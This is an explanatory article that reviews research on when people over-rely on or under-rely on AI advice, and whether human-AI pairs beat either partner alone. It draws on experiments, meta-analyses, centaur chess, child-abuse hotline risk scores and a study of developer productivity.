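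The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 may be a much graver case of people failing to check a machine, but its cause is disputed. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, in which Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

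### Testing the account with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh drawbacks and benefits in roughly this way. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25% for someone guessing at random.

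Some people also saw the AI's route to the exit as an explanation, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. Four of the studies changed how much effort it took to check the AI's answer or the reward for a correct answer.

| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze (25 × 25 squares) instead of an easy one (10 × 10), with no explanation | rose |
| Highlighted route added, easy or medium maze | no detectable change |
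| Highlighted route added, hard maze (50 × 50) | fell |
| Route written out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted, medium or hard maze | rose |
| Highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, hard maze | fell to 0% |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | fell |

These results mostly fit the rule. A highlighted route makes checking a hard maze much quicker, because people can follow one line instead of searching 2,500 squares. Written directions save little effort, and people who got them over-relied about as much as people who got no explanation. In the fifth study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

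Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted route to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. Only 15 people saw the version that turned blue. The AI was right 80% of the time throughout the main tests, so the studies can't show whether people check a more accurate machine less, which is the rule's most worrying prediction.

The rule also doesn't explain well why the volunteers followed the emergency robot. They could have left by the marked exit with almost no effort, and in a real fire a wrong turn could have killed them. Under the rule, they would have followed the robot only if they thought it was very unlikely to be wrong, or that the fire was unlikely to be real. Deference to authority is at least as plausible an explanation.

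### Wrong answers from language models

A chatbot's errors are rarely as visible as a line through a wall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to a language model that keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations its advice was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

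Jones and colleagues found that participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well to the model's accuracy. It persuaded them 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among participants who got no feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference.

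People relied heavily on the model at first and cut back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. People who never learn the right answer can't tell that a machine is performing badly, which is a problem for the claim that people drop such machines.

The experiment made errors unusually hard to notice. In a trial of the questions, 90 students scored 47% on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People who know so little about a question have almost no chance of catching an error by thinking it over. People asking about their own jobs would probably notice more errors.

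In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to each question. They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Rejecting bad advice is much less useful to people who can't find the right answer alone. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 28.9% of those questions right.

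Experts seem somewhat less likely to follow a machine that is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, 66.0% of the tutors' answers and 75.5% of the public's were wrong too. People who worked without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the wrong labels misled some participants. The two percentages overstate the AI's influence, though, because they include mistakes that people would have made anyway.

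*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT about quiz questions, found more cases of students wrongly rejecting advice than wrongly following it. In 46 conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered incorrectly. In only 13 did they follow advice that was both incorrect and irrelevant and get the answer wrong. But they rejected such advice and found the right answer in just nine, so the low count of 13 doesn't show that they were good at spotting errors, and bad advice may do little damage mainly because it is rare.

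People often judge a chatbot's answer by whether it sounds right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Judging answers this way takes little effort, but it catches few errors if wrong answers are as fluent as right ones. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to an AI did significantly less fact-checking on medical questions and performed worse.

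### Measuring appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 16 of which reported the share of final decisions that were correct. That share can be high just because people follow a machine that is usually right.

To separate compliance from good judgement, researchers can ask people for an answer before they see the machine's advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and ten of the 22 studies use:

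- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 75 right, and their errors are unrelated. We would expect both to be right on 45 questions, only the AI on 30, only the person on 15, and neither on 10. If people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with them, three users could have the following results.

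| User | Correct final answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 75 | 100% | 0% |
| Never follows the AI | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Switches on 20 of the 30 questions and holds firm on 10 of the 15 | 75 | 67% | 67% |

The user who always follows the AI and the one who chooses when to follow it both get 75 questions right, but only the second uses judgement, and the two measures show this difference. If someone gives way to the AI at random in a fixed share of disagreements, their two scores will add up to 100% on average, whatever that share is. A total above 100%, such as the 133% in the last row, is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

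These measures ask people to commit to an answer first, which may make them think harder than they would in everyday use, when they often see the machine's answer before forming their own.

### Following more without judging better

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show that a rise in compliance can easily look like better judgement. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a multi-modal AI system, which combined photographs with technical specifications. Three car experts had established the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

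Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some people also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some also saw written explanations, and some saw both. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as making the correct final decision, which people can do by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. The table gives each of these two outcomes as a share of all decisions.

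| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people did not get better at detecting errors. The share who followed the AI rose from 67.8% to 77.4% when it was right, and by almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%, when it was wrong. People made more correct decisions because they followed the AI more and it was usually right. If it had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes would have reduced the share of correct decisions by about one percentage point.

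When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them to people raised the share who followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut the share who overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

In this set of listings, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts matched, so agreement was uninformative. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they weren't independent. But the participants had no way of knowing that agreement was uninformative, and they got no feedback from which to learn it. With many real systems, it would be reasonable to treat agreement as a good sign.

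The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. Explanations significantly increased correct decisions, but the gain from separate verdicts could be due to chance. People overrode wrong advice significantly less often when they got separate verdicts, while explanations had no detectable effect on how often they did so.

### Explanations, confidence displays and forced reflection

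Explanations are a popular remedy for over-reliance, but they often don't work well. The car and maze studies suggest a reason, which is that an explanation of how an AI reached its answer may make the answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. If an airline's chatbot links to the refund policy, for example, a customer can check its claim in seconds.

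General warnings that AI can make mistakes do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice to much the same extent with or without the standard warning. People who see such a warning still don't know which answers to check, and checking is no easier. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail were more useful, and helped people detect errors in three types of task.

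A confidence display could in principle do the same for each answer. Suppose the analyst's 95% program marks half of its spreadsheets "sure" and half "unsure", and is right about 99% of the first half and 91% of the second. Checking a spreadsheet takes 3 minutes, and it saves an average of 4.3 minutes if the spreadsheet is marked unsure but only half a minute if it is marked sure. If she checks only the unsure ones instead of none, the expected time she loses to checking and missed errors falls from 3 minutes per spreadsheet to 2.3, and the errors she misses fall from 5% to 1.4%.

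The evidence for displaying a machine's confidence is weaker than the arithmetic argument for it. Raees and Papangelis include uncertainty displays in their list of remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a more promising result, in which matching a language model's explanations to its internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy. A display also helps only if the machine's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, but Kelly and colleagues found that language models gave most of their wrong answers without hedging.

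Making people think for themselves first has better support. For instance, designers can make people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Raees and Papangelis count these "cognitive forcing" methods among the few that improved appropriate reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such methods also made people follow correct advice less. People followed advice less whether it was right or wrong, whereas in the car study they followed it more in both cases. Participants also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants satisfied users may be reluctant to adopt the most effective design.

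Another option is to hide the AI's answer. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people solved parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers. People who saw the candidate answers improved when the model was right but did not improve significantly when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear in the group that worked without them.

A required check takes as long as a voluntary one. If the analyst's employer made her check every spreadsheet from the 95% program, the average time she loses to checking and missed errors would rise from 3 minutes per spreadsheet to 3.6, while the share of spreadsheets with errors she misses would fall from 5% to 1%. Checking every spreadsheet therefore takes more time than it saves if each missed error wastes 60 minutes in all. It saves time overall once that total exceeds 75 minutes, for example because a colleague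 loses another 20 minutes each time.

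## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

A person who always knew when to follow a machine and when to overrule it would be right whenever either of them was right, so the pair would never do worse than the better of the two alone. Real pairs' scores therefore indirectly measure how closely people's reliance on a machine matches its performance from case to case.

Researchers judge a person and a machine working together by two standards. The pair achieves augmentation if the person does better with the machine than without it, and synergy if the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. A study that never tests the machine alone can show augmentation, but not whether the job needed the person. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that studies often show augmentation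 without establishing synergy.

### When overruling a machine pays

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person has the final say. Compared with leaving everything to the machine, she changes the result only when she overrules it, so

*pair's accuracy = machine's accuracy + wrong answers she corrects − right answers she spoils,*

with each term measured as a share of all cases. The pair beats the machine only if she corrects more answers than she spoils.

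*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone because, in every 100 reviews, they rejected four more of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

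If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, we would expect the following in 100 reviews:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 40 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 33 | 12 |

They would disagree on 48 reviews, and the AI would be right on 33 of those. To improve on the AI, people would have to overrule it more than 2.2 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right (33 ÷ 15). In general, the ratio they have to exceed is

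*[machine's accuracy ÷ (1 − machine's accuracy)] ÷ [person's accuracy ÷ (1 − person's accuracy)].*

With perfect judgement, the pair would have scored 88%. People actually scored 69%, the same as they would have by overruling the AI in a random 22% of disagreements. The result gives no sign that they could tell the AI's good advice from its bad, though it doesn't prove they couldn't.

Shared errors make synergy harder. If the same reviews tend to fool both the person and the AI, the person alone might be right on only 7 in 100. The AI alone would then be right on 25, because the difference between these two counts always equals the AI's 18-point lead in accuracy. The ratio of the AI's count to the person's would rise to 3.6.

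### The average result

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) present a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. The agents search for papers, screen the abstracts, read the full texts and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 they had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers. All 420 report peer-reviewed experiments comparing people working alone with people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

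People did better with AI than without it, by an average of about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.53) across 1,955 effect sizes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone.

Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

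The AI agents may have missed studies or misread them. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers themselves and had an AI agent built on a different family of models check more, but they call for larger independent audits. Reassuringly, their conventional 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall looks larger in the newer analysis, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so pairs may not have got any worse.

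### Which tasks and which partners

The 2024 analysis found losses in tasks where people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27) and a gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, as it rests on just 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Creating something usually involves several jobs that a pair can share. A person might decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the detail. In most of the decision experiments, though, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better by both standards. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since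 tasks that split easily may suit pairs for other reasons.

The partners' relative strength mattered even more in the 2024 results. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone suggests that this is because people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

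The hotel-review experiment also included a bird-identification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Assuming the AI's errors were unrelated to people's, a nine-point gain over people alone means that people accepted at least 65% of the AI's good corrections and at most 22% of its bad ones. So people could tell good advice from bad on birds, but there is no sign that they could on reviews.

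Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose people defer to the AI in 35% of disagreements when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, whatever the task. They would score about 64% on the reviews, nine points below the AI, and about 81.5% on the birds, just above their score without it. People who mostly stick to their own answers end up near their own accuracy, which is a good result only if they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

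Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This fits the used-car study, in which explanations led people to follow a usually correct AI but didn't make them better at catching its errors.

### How far the averages apply

Results vary so much between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting what will happen in a particular workplace. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital considering a diagnostic system can't assume that doctors using it will do 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two does better alone, or even that they will do worse.

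Most of the evidence also comes from tasks that researchers set up. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, but people at work may use other arrangements. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from AI in 2026 than other participants. The experiments may therefore understate how much people gain from AI in their own jobs.

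Another objection is that nobody built these systems to be good partners. A developer who trains an AI to be as accurate as possible has no reason to make it strong where its users are weak. An AI that is right 73% of the time but is wrong only on cases people find easy could be more useful to them than one that is right 80% of the time but is wrong on the same cases they are. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that many of the experiments may not have been designed to produce synergy.

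The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs. Researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores, and when the two are close, the one ahead may just have been lucky. A meta-analysis that requires a score for each partner alone leaves out tasks that neither could do alone, where a pair might be most valuable.

These objections are good reasons not to conclude that people and AI can't work well together. But they don't account for the losses, because in the experiments with a stronger AI, people overruled its right answers too often.

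### Combining separate answers

One way around people's poor judgement of advice is not to show them any. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also answers without seeing the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points.

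On average, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. The table shows how many of the 34 would end with the right answer under different policies, based on the average rates that Berger and colleagues report.

| Policy | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
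| Ignore the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Show the person the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Let a second person break the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

When the AI's advice contradicted their own answers, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice. They did better with the advice than alone, but still worse than the AI, as in the meta-analyses.

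The tie-break did much better than advice, but by these averages it only matched the AI, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An employer who could use the AI alone would save those people's time. Where the law or professional ethics requires a person to approve each decision, the tie-break can meet that requirement with little loss of accuracy.

It can also produce real synergy if the people are good enough. Using Berger and colleagues' formula, which assumes that errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the procedure beats the AI when

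*[person's accuracy ÷ (1 − person's accuracy)]² > AI's accuracy ÷ (1 − AI's accuracy).*

If a second person decides whenever the first person and an AI disagree, two people who are each right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time could together be right 90% of the time, the same as the AI alone. In the data on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the predicted accuracy of the combination is 95%. In another study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the predicted accuracy is only 69%. These predictions are somewhat optimistic, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time.

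Larger groups of doctors and AI models show the same benefit. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases by medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers simulated groups by combining individual answers. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but adding people still improved the results, because people often knew the answer when the AI failed. Mixed groups with several people and several models did best.

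The advantage was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses. This makes sense because people and machines that make different kinds of error will rarely choose the same wrong disease, so their agreement is strong evidence that a diagnosis is right. But the doctors never examined a patient or saw the models' answers. The study shows that doctors' and models' judgements contain different information, but it didn't test whether a doctor reading an AI's advice can use that information.

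### Synergy person by person

Averages also hide differences between users. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated how good each of 667 people was at solving problems alone and with AI. The participants answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model.

People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. With either model, people and the model together did better than either did alone. With GPT-4o, people went from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

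The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. The highest estimate of the correlation between solving problems alone and solving them with AI was 0.64. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew gained more from using it, but they were no better at solving problems alone. The least able solvers gained the most, which narrowed the gap between people by about 59%.

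Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to a 2021 dataset in which 1,621 people got advice with explanations from an AI but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing the better of their own answer and the AI's.

Conversation may help because people can ask for the reasoning, test a step and supply what the AI has missed. But the two datasets had different tasks, people and AI systems, so the difference could have other causes. Conversation can also spread errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model that argued for wrong answers persuaded people about half the time when they got no feedback. Both models that Riedl and Weidmann studied are far behind today's best, which leave people fewer errors to correct.

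### Chess after the machines improved

Better machines make synergy harder in two ways. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the machine's.

| Machine's accuracy | How many times as often she must overrule wrong answers as right ones | Most she could add with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 19 points |
| 90% | 3 | 7.5 points |
| 95% | 6.3 | 3.8 points |
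| 99% | 33 | 0.8 points |

Chess went through stages like those in this table in about two decades. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let players use as much computer help as they liked. People called a player with a chess program, or engine, a centaur. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs using three computers won the 2005 event against teams of strong grandmasters. Before that, the last machine still playing without human help lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

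Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote about the amateurs' win in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He argued that weak players with a good way of working with their machines had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse way of working.

One tournament is weak evidence for that, and the machines soon did better. A 32-processor computer playing alone came first among 112 participants in the qualifying round of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge 850 performances from the freestyle events and a similar number by computers in the same years. Even in these years, the centaurs' best, their lead depended on the measure. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched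 the later engine's moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

People kept an advantage longest in slower games. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that some players thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move. In faster games, a person who tried to improve on the engine could do more harm than good.

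Skill at chess also gave players little advantage in centaur games, in which a person plays with an engine's help. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments in which engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. In ordinary games, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points, but in centaur games that advantage almost disappeared. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or negatively related, to their skill at chess. Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

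Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, was the last form of chess in which centaurs, or people paired with engines, could still hope to beat an engine alone. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes spending 37 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn, a plan too long for the engines of the time to calculate. The game was still a draw. The next championship ended in 2025 with ten players sharing the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the championship's 136 games were draws and that the other ten were decided because one competitor died.

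The many draws don't prove that people add nothing, because every player had a strong engine. One participant in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, suggests a better test, in which a champion and his engines play against an unmodified engine run by a novice. Another rejects the argument that people must add something because they still play. People may play for enjoyment or titles, so the survival of centaur chess is poor evidence that centaurs are better than engines.

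People disagree about whether other work will go the same way. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern as saying that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade before the human partner became a liability. A commenter objects that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most of what people do. Gwern replies that enthusiasts for centaurs were happy to generalise from chess while it suited them. The commenter has a point, because an engine can play a whole game of chess, while most jobs include parts that a machine can't yet do or that people want to decide for themselves. But for any single task that a machine can do from start to finish, the table above applies, and a pair that has synergy today may lose it with the machine's next version. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program now does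 even the centaur's old job of choosing between engines that disagree.

### What the losses say about reliance

The average losses suggest that people don't rely on a machine exactly when it performs well. When the machine is more accurate than the person but the pair does worse than the machine alone, the person must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This loss comes from under-reliance on particular answers, even among people who use the machine all the time. Over-reliance can't cause it, because someone who accepted every answer would do exactly as well as the machine.

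Despite these losses, most people in the experiments did better with AI than alone, so using it was the right choice if their only alternative was to work unaided. The common view can therefore be true of the decision to use a machine but false of the many smaller decisions about when to follow it.

An employer usually decides whether to use the machine alone, and needs to know how well it performs when no one overrules it. More than 90% of the comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis come from experiments that never measured this.

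## Whether workers can tell when a machine helps them

Many employers let their workers decide whether a machine is worth using. Workers have taken up AI chatbots faster than any other new technology, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) cite. This rapid uptake is good evidence of chatbots' usefulness only if workers notice when a tool helps them.

A worker has to judge both whether each suggestion is good and whether having the tool leaves her better off overall. Studies of people at work suggest that they are much better at the first judgement than the second.

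### Support agents and suggested replies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The company piloted an AI assistant in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and then gave it to agents at different times. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

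The staggered introduction let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by about 15%, from roughly two. Agents followed 38% of its suggestions on average. The 20% of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained 10%, while the 20% who followed the most gained nearly 25%.

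Agents also followed more suggestions as they gained experience with the assistant. Those with over a year in the job followed 30% at first and those with less than three months followed 37%, but the gap closed within five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this consistent with sceptical agents coming to value the suggestions. This pattern is the study's best evidence that workers noticed the benefit.

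But the agents who gained most did not increase their use the most. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Highly skilled agents still increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else.

Perhaps the best agents found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one. They may also not have noticed the harm, because an agent can see that a chat went quickly, but a small fall in customer satisfaction shows up only in an average over many chats. In a survey for *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, 77% of agents agreed that AI suggestions made them faster, and about two thirds agreed that they improved the quality of their service.

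Agents who ignored the assistant had less chance to find out what it could do. When it broke down, agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from it. Agents who had mostly ignored it showed no such improvement. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are rough, but they fit the hot stove effect, since an agent who never tries a suggestion can't see how a customer would have responded to it.

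### Child-abuse calls and miscalculated scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-abuse hotline a tool that turned official records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The staff used the score, along with the call and the records, to decide whether to investigate a family. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

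De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test whether people can catch a machine's errors. They examined 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and recalculated the scores. Staff had paid attention to the tool. Among referrals whose correct score would have put them in the highest-risk group, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards.

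But staff didn't follow the tool blindly. They dismissed a third of the referrals it placed in the highest-risk group, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

| What staff saw | Share they investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Highest-risk label, all referrals | 66% |
| Highest-risk label, given by mistake | 57% |

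If staff had relied only on the score on the screen, the first two rows would match. Their extra concern was also justified. Among the referrals they investigated with a score of 11 to 15, the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff could have done this without noticing that any score was wrong. Suppose a screener forms her own opinion from the call and the records, then averages it with the score. She will investigate more of the underrated families because her own opinion of their risk is higher. Staff corrected many individual errors but don't seem to have discovered the fault itself, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs.

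The workers also mostly corrected errors that made a score too low. When a family's score was too high, they were not clearly less likely to investigate, except at the highest scores. This may have been deliberate, since overlooking an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Screeners who join later and train with the score may be worse at noticing when it doesn't fit the case.

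### Judges and hiring managers

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar study of judges in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. The study found that judges tended to discount mistakenly severe recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, whereas someone who was simply good at spotting errors would have corrected both.

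Courts have also given judges scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters expected a large, lasting drop in the number of people in jail, but the studies De-Arteaga and colleagues review found a much smaller drop or none, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. This suggests that judges were responding to something other than errors in the scores, although the pattern can't prove that the overrides were wrong.

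More direct evidence of harmful overrides comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that employ low-skilled service workers and introduced job tests. New employees stayed about 15% longer once firms used the tests. But managers who more often hired against the tests' recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. If managers had overruled the tests mainly because they had information the tests didn't capture, their exceptions should have turned out well.

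Managers and judges can overrule a machine's good recommendations for years without seeing any evidence that they are wrong. A manager has to wait months to find out how long a new employee stays, and she never learns how the applicant she rejected would have done. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't learn whether he would have come back for his trial.

These courts and firms used statistical scores and tests that predate today's language models. But evidence about rejected applicants and jailed defendants would be lacking with any type of machine, even a better one.

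### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence that workers can misjudge a tool comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

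The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's models of the time.

Developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction they believed they had seen.

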